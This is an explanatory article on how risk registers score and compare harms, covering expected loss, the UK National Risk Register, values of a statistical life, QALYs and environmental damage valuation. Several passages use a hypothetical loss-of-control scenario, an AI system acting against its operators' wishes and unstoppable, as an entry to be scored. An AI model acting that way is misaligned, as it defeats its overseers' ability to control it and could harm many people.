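# Valuing and weighting AI harms in risk registers, including catastrophic and irreversible harms

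## Risk registers and what their consequence scores mean

A risk register is a list of things that could go wrong. Each entry has a likelihood and a consequence. It usually also has an owner, who is responsible for the risk, and controls, which are measures meant to make the event less likely or less harmful. Hospitals, banks, engineering projects and governments keep registers mostly to decide which risks get attention and money first.

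Artificial intelligence (AI) makes that ranking awkward because it puts very different harms on one list. Someone might have to rank three AI entries: criminals use cloned voices to defraud bank customers, hospital software malfunctions and patients die, and an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The first harm is financial and the second is loss of life, while the third, a loss-of-control scenario, could range from a costly disruption to an unprecedented disaster.

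### Expected loss

The standard tool is expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. Suppose the fraud has a 40% chance of happening in the period the register covers and would cost £300 million. Its expected loss is 0.4 × £300 million, or £120 million. If the malfunction has a 10% chance of happening and would kill 12 people, its expected loss is 1.2 deaths.

The two results are in different units, pounds and deaths, so the order of the entries depends on the monetary value given to a death. At £100 million per death, the entries tie (120 ÷ 1.2 = 100). The fraud ranks first below that value, and the malfunction ranks first above it.

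Loss of control is also difficult to score because nobody knows what loss to enter. At a probability of one in a thousand, a scenario that kills 100 people has an expected loss of 0.1 deaths and ranks below the malfunction. A scenario that kills a million people has an expected loss of 1,000 deaths, more than 800 times that of the malfunction. A careful risk owner would give the milder scenario a higher probability, which would narrow the gap. Even so, the owner's choice of scenario, made before any multiplication, largely determines the result.

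Expected loss is also an average, so a certain loss of £1 million has the same expected loss as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £1 billion. If losing £1 billion would bankrupt an organisation, it has good reason to rank the two risks differently.

### Consequence, severity, valuation and weight

A single score often combines four things that need separate names. The consequence is the harm that would follow if the event happened, such as the deaths of 12 patients. Severity rates how bad that consequence is, for example as level 2 out of 5. Valuation expresses the harm in a common unit such as money or healthy life-years, so an analyst who values a death at £2 million would value the 12 deaths at £24 million. Weight is how much one kind of harm counts relative to another when someone combines them. For example, human welfare might make up half of the overall score and economic damage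 a quarter.

Two people can agree on the first of these and disagree on any of the others. When a meeting argues over whether an AI risk is "a 4 or a 5", one person may expect fewer deaths, another may read the scale differently, and a third may think deaths should count for more against money. They will make little progress until they notice that they disagree about different things. Valuation and weight also overlap, because pricing every harm in pounds also sets the harms' relative weights. If a register combines severity scores instead, the weights have to be set separately, and simply adding the scores weights them equally.

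Severity levels form an ordinal scale, which gives only their order, although their numbering tempts people to do arithmetic with them. Level 4 is worse than level 3 by an unstated amount, and relabelling the five levels 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 would lose no information. That relabelling can change which of two risks has the higher average or product of scores, so these calculations have no fixed meaning. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal steps are equal differences and averages make sense, although 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Deaths and pounds are measured on ratio scales, which have a true zero, so 20 deaths are twice as many as 10. Multiplying probability by loss requires a ratio scale, because the loss when nothing happens has to be zero.

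### The UK National Risk Register

Governments face the same ranking problem over a much wider range of harms. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. Its 95 entries (87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios) include terrorist attacks, heatwaves, pandemics and the loss of drinking water.

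Each entry in the UK's National Risk Register is a reasonable worst-case scenario, which the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk after officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. According to an official description published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the department that owns a risk first agrees the scenario and then fills in a spreadsheet of likelihoods and impacts, using the same impact criteria for every scenario. Panels of outside experts challenge the results. Because each entry covers only one scenario, multiplying its likelihood by its impact gives an expected loss that leaves out both the milder versions of the risk and the extremes that officials excluded.

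"Impact" here is the register's word for consequence, and it has seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. Human welfare takes in deaths, injuries, illness and evacuations. Behaviour takes in public outrage, which has no natural unit at all. Departments score each dimension from 0 to 5 for the scope, scale and duration of the harm. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) has example bands for three of the indicators behind those scores:

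| Level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The first two casualty bands overlap in the original, probably because 16 was misprinted as 18, since the other casualty limits are double the death limits. The bands seem to have changed little between editions. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons* gave the top level of the 2023 register as more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives "moderate" in the 2026 register as up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties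 and hundreds of millions of pounds, which matches level 3 in the table.

The scale is logarithmic, with each level's limit five times the one below for deaths and ten times for cost. A scenario two levels up in the deaths column therefore kills roughly 25 times as many people, so the levels in that column show roughly how much worse one scenario is than another, as well as which is worse. The scale gives no such ratio between one column and another, or between the columns and public outrage.

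Officials then combine the seven scores into one overall impact score. In the 2015 edition of the UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, which had five dimensions, the overall impact was their mean. The 2025 edition says only that officials combine the scores, and the 2026 guide describes the overall impact as driven by the most severe consequences across the seven dimensions. These rules can rank the same risks differently. Readers also cannot infer a death toll from an overall score. Infosecurity Magazine attached "fatalities of up to 200" to a cyber attack on data centres because the government rates it moderate, but a moderate rating could reflect disruption to essential services with very few deaths.

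### Reading the matrix

The likelihood-consequence matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other, so the worst risks sit in the corner where both are high. The UK likelihood scale has five levels: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. The top level starts at only 25% because every risk in the assessment is fairly unlikely.

On these bands, the hypothetical fraud, at 40% and £300 million, scores 5 for likelihood and 3 for impact. The malfunction, at 10% and 12 deaths, scores 4 and 2. Both of the fraud's scores are higher, so the matrix places a £300 million loss above 12 deaths, although nobody has stated what a death is worth. The loss-of-control scenario, with a million deaths, scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The matrix alone cannot determine whether this scenario is worse than the fraud, because the scenario has the higher impact score but the fraud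 has the higher likelihood score.

The likelihood axis also poses problems for AI risks. Officials assess malicious risks over two years and all others over five, reasoning that malicious threats change faster. That is a sensible reason for a shorter forecast, but both sets of scores go on the same grid. A malicious risk with a 12% chance over two years scores 4. If the rate held steady, its chance over five years would be about 27%, and it would score 5. An AI-enabled attack can therefore look less likely than an AI malfunction that is actually rarer. The percentage also measures only the chance that a scenario happens at least once, so a fraud that recurs every month can get the same score as one that happens once. Many AI harms recur, and multiplying likelihood by impact will understate their total impact.

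Any event that kills more than 1,000 people scores 5, the top of the impact scale, so a loss-of-control scenario that killed 1,001 people would score the same as one that killed a million. If the death bands kept rising by a factor of five, the death of everyone in the UK would be level 11 and the death of everyone on Earth level 14. In the 2026 matrix, a pandemic from an unknown pathogen is in the same cell as a failure of water infrastructure, with both rated catastrophic and 5–25% likely. The pandemic scenario assumes that up to half of the population, or tens of millions of people, falls ill, while the threshold for the top level is 2,000 casualties. Officials also score mainly domestic impacts, even for events abroad, which leaves out most of the harm from a global disaster.

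The register is mainly for emergency planning. The government builds general capabilities, such as stockpiles and response teams, to deal with consequences that many risks share. For that purpose, a planner may need to know only that a scenario would overwhelm normal services. Each score has a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions, and outside factors that could alter the result. But the grid is misleading when readers treat it as a ranking of how much each risk matters.

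### Acute and chronic risks

AI has no cell of its own on the matrix, which covers only acute risks and scores them for likelihood and impact. The government defines acute risks as discrete events that call for an emergency response, such as floods. Chronic risks, such as climate change, are continuous challenges that wear down the economy, security or way of life over years.

Chronic risks were part of the register until 2020. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* now assesses them separately, covering 26 risks in seven themes, including "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence". It uses scenario workshops and maps of how risks affect one another, because the government considers the usual probabilistic assessment less effective for systemic and enduring risks. There is a good case for that, since AI is a technology in general use and asking for the probability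 that it "happens" makes no sense. Fraud is also on the chronic list, so the £300 million fraud in the example might never be placed on the matrix.

AI affects the matrix through other entries. The Cabinet Office, the department that runs the register, said in its *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) for an earlier edition that AI has implications for both chronic and acute risks. The 2026 guide requires risk owners to provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, show up in acute events and make them worse. Its example is cyber attack, where AI can automate the launch of attacks, speed them up and lower the skill an attacker needs.

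AI changes an entry's expected loss by *p*₁*L*₁ − *p*₀*L*₀, where *p*₀ and *L*₀ are the probability and loss without AI, and *p*₁ and *L*₁ are the probability and loss with it. The full contribution of AI would be the sum of these differences over every entry it affects. A five-level score is too coarse to show these differences. If AI raised the chance of a cyber attack from 6% to 24%, the entry would stay at likelihood 4, while a rise from 4% to 6% would move it from 3 to 4. Because the differences are spread over many entries with many owners, the published matrix doesn't show their total.

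Loss of control fits this arrangement worst. An AI system that escaped its operators' control and did serious damage would be a discrete event requiring an emergency response, which is how the government defines an acute risk. In February 2026, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent member of parliament, asked whether the next edition of the register would include such scenarios. Dan Jarvis (2026), a minister at the Cabinet Office, did not say in his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security*. He replied that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which covers national security, defence, the economy and society and includes loss-of-control scenarios.

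When the 2026 edition came out five months later, the government still classed AI as a chronic risk. The guide describes additions that include a digital resilience failure, attacks on data and water infrastructure, and interference in democracy, but none is a loss-of-control scenario. Jarvis did not give likelihoods or impacts for the scenarios in the department's register, or say whether officials there score them on the same five levels.

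## Putting a value on deaths and injuries

The hypothetical bank fraud and hospital malfunction rank equally if a death is valued at £100 million. Government economists have spent decades working out what figure to use, mainly to decide how much to spend on safer roads, workplaces and air. Their standard measure is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total a group would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death.

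### The value of a statistical life

A person's VSL is the amount they are willing to pay for a reduction in their risk of dying, divided by that reduction. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $130 for a measure that cuts their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Each person's VSL is $130 ÷ (1/100,000), or $13 million. Together, they would pay the same $13 million and could expect one fewer death.

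The life is "statistical" because nobody knows whose it will be. If the risks are independent, there is about a 37% chance that the measure saves nobody and a 26% chance that it saves two or more people. People in the group have shown only how much money they would give up for a slightly lower risk of death, not what price they would put on their own lives.

Economists usually model this choice with a person who has wealth *w*, a probability of death *p*, and no use for money after death. The person's expected utility is (1 − *p*)*u*(*w*), where *u*(*w*) is the satisfaction of being alive with that wealth. The rate at which they will trade money for a tiny change in risk is then

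VSL = *u*(*w*) ÷ [(1 − *p*)*u*′(*w*)],

where *u*′(*w*) is the extra satisfaction from one more dollar. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person, so the VSL rises with wealth. It also rises with *p*, because money is worth less to someone who may not live to spend it.

### Wages and surveys

Economists can estimate a VSL from wages. If two jobs are alike except that one pays $1,300 a year more and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, the workers who take it accept $13 million in extra pay per expected death. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists compare thousands of workers and use statistics to control for things like education and industry.

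The main bias in wage-risk studies comes from factors they fail to control for. Dangerous jobs are often also dirty or unpleasant, and an analysis that omits those conditions will overestimate the extra pay for danger by including pay for the conditions. Selection can bias the estimate downward, because the people who mind danger least are the most likely to take dangerous jobs. The method also assumes that workers know the risks and could have found safer work.

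Researchers can instead ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk. Surveys can cover people and risks that wage data can't, such as retired people breathing polluted air. But respondents aren't spending real money, and most people struggle with tiny probabilities. Someone might offer $130 for a risk cut of 1 in 100,000 and only $150 for a cut twice as large. The first answer implies a VSL of $13 million and the second $7.5 million, so the estimate would be more than 40% lower just because the researcher asked about the larger cut.

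HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising spending and regulation, warns that survey answers are often biased or inconsistent. It tells officials to use survey answers only when robust evidence from people's behaviour is not available.

The evidence is plentiful. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, cite a 2025 review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that compared 277 studies from 49 countries. This literature has been scrutinized for a long time, and they take this as a sign that its uncertainties are acceptable for public policy. Scrutiny helps, but averaging many studies does not remove a bias they share.

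### The US and UK figures

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives a VSL of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) set the VSL at $9.1 million for 2012, and the department has since adjusted that figure for changes in prices and real incomes.

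The UK equivalent is the value of a prevented fatality (VPF), and the official figure is in the Department for Transport's *TAG data book*. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publishes its own value for deaths at work, which is a fair guide to the UK figure. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, or about $2.9 million at $1.30 to the pound. The US figure is nearly five times as high.

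Income explains some of the gap, but even if Americans earned twice as much and would pay twice as much for safety, the US figure would still be more than double the British one. Differences in what the two figures include don't explain the rest. According to Transport Scotland's *Collision Costs*, the British road value adds lost output and medical costs to a human cost based on willingness to pay, which should make it larger.

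Most of the gap probably comes from method. The US figure comes from wage studies and the British one from surveys, and the British evidence is old. *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, a report by the transport research company TRL, notes that the willingness-to-pay method has not changed since 1997, nor the lost-output method since 1993. The London Economic reported on an academic study that called the UK value, then about £1.8 million, invalid and proposed £8.59 million, which would close most of the gap with the US figure.

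None of these values comes near £100 million. The malfunction's 1.2 expected deaths come to £2.7 million at HSE's figure and about £13 million at the US figure, against £120 million for the fraud. HM Treasury prefers officials to count what fraudsters take as a loss to society rather than a transfer of money. The fraud therefore ranks first on either country's value, at least if the malfunction causes no harm other than deaths.

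### Injuries

Agencies usually set the monetary value of an injury at a fraction of that of a death. The Department for Transport divided its road casualty values for 2012 into lost output, medical costs and human costs. The table shows the sums of these parts alongside HSE's more recent values for workplace injuries.

| Harm | Value per case | Share of a death |
|---|---|---|
| Road death (2012 prices) | £1,703,823 | 100% |
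| Serious road injury | £191,463 | 11% |
| Slight road injury | £14,760 | 0.9% |
| Death at work (2025 prices) | £2,264,000 | 100% |
| Work injury, 7 or more days off | £45,600 | 2% |
| Work injury, up to 6 days off | £1,300 | 0.06% |

Under the road values, about 9 serious injuries or 115 slight ones count as much as one death. If the hospital malfunction killed 12 patients, seriously injured 60 and slightly injured 300, the injuries would add the equivalent of 9.3 deaths, for a total of 21.3. The malfunction would still rank below the fraud. The National Risk Register gives injuries much more weight. Its casualty limits are double its death limits, so two casualties of any kind can move an entry as far up the scale as one death.

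The fractions depend heavily on how an agency groups injuries. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A4.1 Social Impact Appraisal* defines a serious injury as one that needs hospital treatment and has lasting effects, whereas HSE's upper category includes anyone who misses a week of work. Both values are averages, so a register owner who used one would understate the harm from an AI failure that mostly caused brain damage, which would be much worse than 11% of a death per victim.

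### Life-years, QALYs and DALYs

A VSL gives every death the same value, whether the victim is 25 or 80, while life-years measure how much life each death takes away. *Annexe 5* (2020), a research paper on the UK government's website, explains how analysts derive the value of a life-year from an existing VPF. In the simplest version, they divide the VPF by the average victim's remaining years. If that victim had 40 years left, HSE's £2,264,000 would come to £56,600 a year. Discounting later years at 1.5% would raise this to about £76,000, because the same total would be divided by fewer effective years.

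A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) also accounts for health. One year in full health is 1 QALY, and a year at half quality is 0.5. A disability-adjusted life-year (DALY) measures loss, so more DALYs are worse. It adds the years lost to early death to the years lived with a disability, with each year of disability multiplied by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). For early deaths, analysts normally use one standard life expectancy for each age, so a victim's existing illness does not make the death count for less.

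Suppose an AI triage system could make either of two errors. One would kill a healthy 25-year-old who would otherwise live 55 more years at an average quality of 0.9. The other would kill a chronically ill 80-year-old who would otherwise live 8 more years at a quality of 0.6. Suppose also that the standard table used for DALYs gives a 25-year-old 65 more years and an 80-year-old 11 more.

| Measure of loss | One 25-year-old | One 80-year-old | Eight such 80-year-olds |
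|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (VSL) | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Life-years | 55 | 8 | 64 |
| QALYs | 49.5 | 4.8 | 38.4 |
| DALYs | 65 | 11 | 88 |

If each error kills one person, the two are equally bad when measured by deaths, but the young person's death is between 6 and 10 times as bad as the old person's when measured by life-years, DALYs or QALYs. If the second error would kill eight old people, it is worse when measured by deaths, life-years or DALYs, but the single young death is still worse when measured by QALYs.

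The money values vary just as much. *Cost Benefit Analysis* (Livermore, 2025), a Treasury minister's written answer, gives the Green Book value of a QALY as £70,000 in 2020–21 prices. At that value, without discounting, the young person's death is worth about £3.5 million and the old person's £336,000, while the HSE figure is £2.3 million for both.

The QALY itself has more than one official value. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) reported that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service, generally used £20,000–30,000 per QALY. At those values, the figure for the young person's death falls to between £1.0 million and £1.5 million.

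The committee also lists criticisms of QALYs, including that the quality ratings often come from surveys or models instead of the patients' own preferences. A more serious problem is that saving a disabled or chronically ill person counts for less than saving a healthy person of the same age. That is hard to defend in a register of AI harms, especially one that may list discrimination. QALYs are more useful when the harm is mainly illness and a count of deaths would miss most of it.

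*Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements* (Nielsen and Chilton, accepted by *Risk Analysis* in March 2026) proposes gains in life expectancy as a common measure, so that departments could compare results while still estimating values in their own ways. This would make their disagreements easier to see, but someone would still have to decide whether to give more weight to years of life or to deaths.

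### The EPA's decision to stop monetising health benefits

For decades, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used VSLs to value the deaths that its clean-air rules would prevent. When it tightened the standard for fine particles in 2024, it estimated that the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032.

In January 2026, EPA (2026) announced in its economic analysis of a rule on gas turbine emissions that it would no longer put a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, although it would still count the emissions. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported that the same language will apply to all proposals from the agency's air office.

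EPA cites uncertainty as its reason, arguing that its past figures gave the public "a false sense of precision", particularly when it applied one national average benefit to every ton of pollution. A ton does more harm in some areas than others because exposure and atmospheric chemistry vary. EPA also doubts its estimates for air that already meets national standards, and says it will not monetise health impacts until it is confident enough in its models. A spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that EPA can consider and value a health impact without monetising it.

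Hubbell and Krupnick, of the research institution Resources for the Future, reject this reasoning. They point out that the EPA had published confidence intervals and sensitivity tests for decades, and that expert panels repeatedly supported its methods. They also cite evidence that fine particles kill people even at concentrations below the national standard.

Their most telling criticism is that EPA's cost estimates are uncertain too, but the agency still published them and gave their uncertainty a single short paragraph. In the turbine analysis, industry's estimated net savings for 2025–2032 are between $33.8 million and $87.0 million at a 3% discount rate. That range reflects only whether companies build two or four high-efficiency turbines in each five-year period. The estimated change in nitrogen oxide emissions goes from a rise of 41–88 tons in 2027 to a fall of 15–296 tons in 2032.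 Because tons can't be subtracted from dollars, the savings are the only total in the analysis.

EPA has a point about national averages, but removing the VSL does not reduce most of the uncertainties the agency lists, which are about the consequence, that is, how many people will fall ill or die. The agency could have published a range of deaths or a range of money values. Defra, Britain's environment department, did the latter a month earlier in its *Damage cost update 2025* (2025), which gave low, central and high values per tonne of pollutant.

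An omitted value also tends to count as zero. The Green Book warns that leaving out the VPF would effectively treat human safety as worthless. Similarly, if the owner of a loss-of-control entry in an AI register leaves the loss blank because the estimate is poor, the entry drops out of any ranking by expected loss, however much the owner worries about it.

### Income, price and consent

People with more money will pay more for safety, so a VSL based strictly on willingness to pay would be higher for rich people than for poor people. Governments avoid this within their own countries by using one average value for everyone, but the difference between countries remains. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, say that analysts must therefore also examine how costs and benefits fall on different populations. They project that the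 global average VSL will rise by about 160% by 2100, to 9.77 million international dollars, a unit that adjusts for price differences between countries. Before any discounting, a death in 2100 would count for about 2.6 times as much as one now.

One reply is to weight money by how much it matters to the people concerned. The Green Book does this for changes in income, using a weight of (median income ÷ the group's income)^1.3. A group on half the median income gets a weight of about 2.5. If its members would pay half as much for safety as people on the median income, applying that weight would make one of their deaths count 1.2 times as much as the death of someone on the median income, so the bias would slightly favour the poorer group instead.

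Giving every death the same value is simpler for a register that covers several countries. The usual argument for using each population's own willingness to pay instead is weak when an AI developer pays for the controls and people elsewhere bear the risk, because the argument is that people shouldn't have to buy more safety than they want.

Other critics think it is wrong to put any price on life. The usual reply is that a VSL prices a change in risk, and that every safety budget implies such a price even if nobody writes it down. Suppose a government spends £20 million on a rail programme that costs £10 million per death prevented, and turns down a road programme that costs £2 million per death prevented. Moving the money to the road programme would prevent ten deaths instead of two.

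The example is persuasive, but it only requires counting deaths. A price becomes necessary when deaths have to be compared with something else, such as the losses of fraud victims. A risk register requires that comparison, so its owner sets a price whether or not they state it. Still, the critics are right that a price leaves things out. Two events that each kill 12 people are given the same value even if one was an accident and the other was murder, and a society may have good reasons to treat them differently.

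The objection from consent is harder to answer. Wage studies observe workers who accept small risks for pay, so they provide little evidence of what those workers would accept for large ones. Someone who takes $1,300 for an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death would probably refuse $13 million for certain death. This matches the formula, in which the VSL grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. Bystanders to an AI system may not have agreed to any risk or received anything in return.

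Defenders of the VSL can reply that it estimates how much a reduction in risk is worth to the people who would benefit, not whether they consented to the risk. A regulator needs that estimate even when someone else imposed the risk. This reasoning works well for choosing between protective measures, but whether a developer may impose a risk because the benefits exceed the VSL is a question about rights and authority that no valuation can settle.

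### A rate for small changes in risk

The VSL is a rate that applies only to small changes in each person's risk. A register's consequence column, however, describes the harm once the event has happened. At HSE's figure, the malfunction's 12 deaths are worth £27 million, but that number makes sense only as a step towards an expected loss, before anyone knows who the 12 will be. It is not a limit on what a hospital should spend to save 12 patients already in danger. The Green Book says its values are not for emergencies or rescues.

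A very large disaster can still pose a small risk to each person. If a loss-of-control scenario has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million of the UK's roughly 69 million people, the average person's risk is about 1 in 69,000, which is close to the risk in the $130 example. The expected loss is 1,000 deaths, which is £2.3 billion at HSE's figure, or about £33 per person. Whether a million deaths in one event should count for more than that is a separate question.

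The value of a statistical life (VSL) does not work as a rate when each person's own risk is large. At $13 million per expected death, removing a 1 in 10 risk of death would cost $1.3 million per person, which most people could not pay however much they wanted to live. They could demand far more to accept such a risk, so willingness to pay and willingness to accept no longer give even roughly the same value. Multiplying a VSL by the world's population extrapolates even further, because it applies a rate measured on risks of around 1 in 10,000 to the certain death of everyone.

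## Putting a value on environmental damage

Environmental damage is harder to value than a risk of death because there is less market evidence. The extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs can be used to estimate how they value a risk of death, but wages don't show what a seabird colony is worth to anyone. Analysts can instead ask people what they would pay to prevent the damage, estimate the cost of replacing what was lost, or rank the damage in words without giving it a monetary value.

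### Use value and existence value

People who fish in a bay or visit its beaches get use value from it. Existence value, which economists also call non-use or passive-use value, is what the bay is worth to people just because it exists, even if they never go. Resources' *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill* gives the example of Prince William Sound in Alaska, whose wildlife and scenery matter to people who have no plans to visit, perhaps because they want future generations to enjoy them.

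Existence value can make up almost all of the loss. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. One estimate of the lost recreation was about $4 million, while the lost existence value, estimated from a survey of the American public, was $2.8 billion, 700 times as much.

Economists can infer use value from behaviour, such as what anglers spend on travel, but they have to rely on surveys for existence value because it can't be inferred this way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources*, critics argue that including existence value can make damage assessments arbitrary. An article in the agricultural economics magazine *Choices* (1993) replies that there are principled reasons to count existence value and only a practical reason to leave it out, that it may be hard to measure. The article is right about what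 belongs in the total, but a register owner still needs to know how good the measurements are.

### Asking people what they would pay

Contingent valuation surveys ask people whether they would pay a stated price to prevent some damage. The answers are "contingent" on the scenario the researchers describe. In *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) report the Exxon Valdez survey they carried out for the State of Alaska.

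Interviewers visited just over 1,000 people at home, with a response rate of 75%. They spent almost half of each 40-minute interview explaining the effects of the spill, a programme that could prevent a similar spill, and how the household would pay for the programme. They told respondents that the oil had killed 75,000 to 150,000 birds, that it threatened no bird species with extinction, and that scientists expected bird numbers to recover within 3 to 5 years. Under the programme, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the sound for ten years. The interviewers then asked whether the respondent would vote for the programme if it cost the household a one-time tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120, with the amount assigned at random.

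The researchers chose a vote on a compulsory tax because it gives people little reason to misreport their views. If the tax is $60, each person does best by voting for the programme if they think it is worth that much, and against it otherwise.

Support fell from 67% at $10 to 34% at $120. The researchers also asked a follow-up question at a higher or lower price, and estimated that the median household would pay about $30. They multiplied this by roughly 90 million English-speaking households to get the $2.8 billion.

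Using the median lowered the estimate. Total willingness to pay is the mean multiplied by the number of households, and a minority who would pay a lot pull the mean above the median. The lowest mean consistent with the answers was $54, for a total of $4.9 billion, and a curve fitted to the same answers gave a mean of $79 and a total of $7.2 billion. Carson and colleagues used the median because it depends less on the assumed shape of the curve, and they generally preferred whichever option gave the lower total.

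Some respondents probably voted "no" for reasons other than the value of the sound. About 18% volunteered that Exxon or the oil companies should pay the full cost, and adjusting for them raised the median to $37. Respondents could easily raise the same objection in a survey about damage from a company's AI system. Because the public already owned the sound, the researchers could arguably have asked what compensation people would accept for the damage. But respondents tend to find that question implausible, so the researchers asked what they would pay, which gives a lower figure.

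A much larger survey followed BP's Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, which released about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Economists working for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) surveyed 3,656 adults in person, with a response rate of 48%. Respondents were told to assume that another such spill would happen within 15 years, and they voted on a programme to prevent the damage from it. Some heard only about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. Others also heard about damage to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. The researchers randomly assigned both the set of harms and the programme's price.

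| One-time tax | Support, smaller set of harms | Support, larger set of harms |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

These votes give a minimum for the mean amount households would pay. With the larger set of harms, 28.1% of people accepted $435, so the calculation counts that share of households at $435 each. Another 6.5% would apparently accept $265 but not $435, so they count at $265. The lower amounts are handled the same way, and people who rejected $15 count as zero. The sum is about $152 per household. The researchers got $153, which they multiplied by 112.6 million households to get $17.2 billion.

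About four-fifths of that sum comes from the people who accepted $435. If many of them would refuse to pay a real tax bill of that size, the true total is much lower, and if many would pay more, it is higher. In a 2016 settlement, BP agreed to pay $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources, about half the survey figure. The details of the settlement are confidential, so it is hard to know how much the survey influenced it.

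### Sensitivity to scope

Many critics of contingent valuation suspect that people pay for the satisfaction of helping, with little regard for how much damage they would prevent. This disregard for scale is called scope insensitivity. The best-known evidence comes from an early 1990s study, reissued as Desvousges (2010), *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation*. Researchers asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

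Those answers can't support a price per bird. The first group offered 4 cents per bird and the third offered less than a twentieth of a cent. If 90 million households each paid 4 cents, one bird would be worth $3.6 million, which is more than HSE's value for a death at work. With the third group's answers, the same calculation gives about $40,000.

Defenders reply that the survey was a poor test because it also described the losses as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population. Respondents who paid attention to those percentages might reasonably have thought all three losses were small.

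The Deepwater Horizon survey is a better test. Support was higher for the larger set of harms at every price, and statistical tests confirmed the difference. The Exxon Valdez survey provides weaker evidence. People who expected a second spill to do more damage would pay more to prevent it, but the comparison wasn't randomised, and people who care more about the environment may also expect worse spills.

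Even so, adding the dolphins, corals, snails, fish and turtles raised the minimum mean only from $136 to $153, about 12%. Economic theory doesn't require a proportional increase, since budgets are limited and people may care less about each additional harm, but nobody knows how large the increase should have been. The surveys are reasonable evidence that people would pay a substantial amount to prevent the particular spill they heard about. But a severity scale also depends on how much worse a spill ten times the size would be, and the surveys are poor evidence for that.

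### Replacing the habitat

Habitat equivalency analysis avoids the survey by calculating how much new habitat would make up for what was lost. NOAA's *Habitat equivalency analysis* (2000) explains that the public can be compensated for past losses with additional resources of the same type. US officials have used the method for seagrass, coral reefs, tidal wetlands and salmon streams. The usual unit is the discounted service-acre-year. It represents everything an acre of healthy habitat provides in a year, such as food and shelter for fish, discounted by how far away that year is.

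The calculation adds up the services lost until the damaged habitat recovers, adds up the services that each acre of new habitat would provide, and divides the first total by the second:

acres needed = Σ *L*ₜ(1 + *r*)⁻ᵗ ÷ Σ *g*ₜ(1 + *r*)⁻ᵗ,

where *L*ₜ is the loss in year *t*, measured in acres of full service, *g*ₜ is the gain from one new acre in that year, and *r* is the discount rate.

Suppose an AI system controlling valves at a chemical plant makes an error, and the leak wipes out 100 acres of marsh for five years, after which the marsh recovers fully. At a 3% discount rate, the loss is 458 discounted service-acre-years. A newly planted acre provides nothing for five years and then 80% of the services of natural marsh for 30 years, which comes to 13.5 discounted service-acre-years. The company would have to plant 34 acres (458 ÷ 13.5) to make up for the loss. At $100,000 an acre, that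 would cost $3.4 million.

The discount rate matters because the new marsh provides its services later than the damaged marsh would have. At 7%, the company would need to plant 58 acres. The result also depends on a judgement that planted marsh is 80% as good as natural marsh.

NOAA notes that scaling a restoration project this way does not require a monetary value for the lost services. That makes the method attractive in a legal dispute, and *Habitat and Resource Equivalency Analysis* reports that US damage assessments nearly always use it or a similar method for other resources. The polluter owes the cost of the restoration plus the cost of the assessment.

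Carson and colleagues doubt that putting a monetary value on the damage can be avoided. They argue that when a spill kills many animals and disrupts an ecosystem for years, we have to know what the loss was worth to the public to tell how much extra habitat would satisfy them. This objection is strong when the replacement differs from what was lost, but weaker when both are marsh in the same bay.

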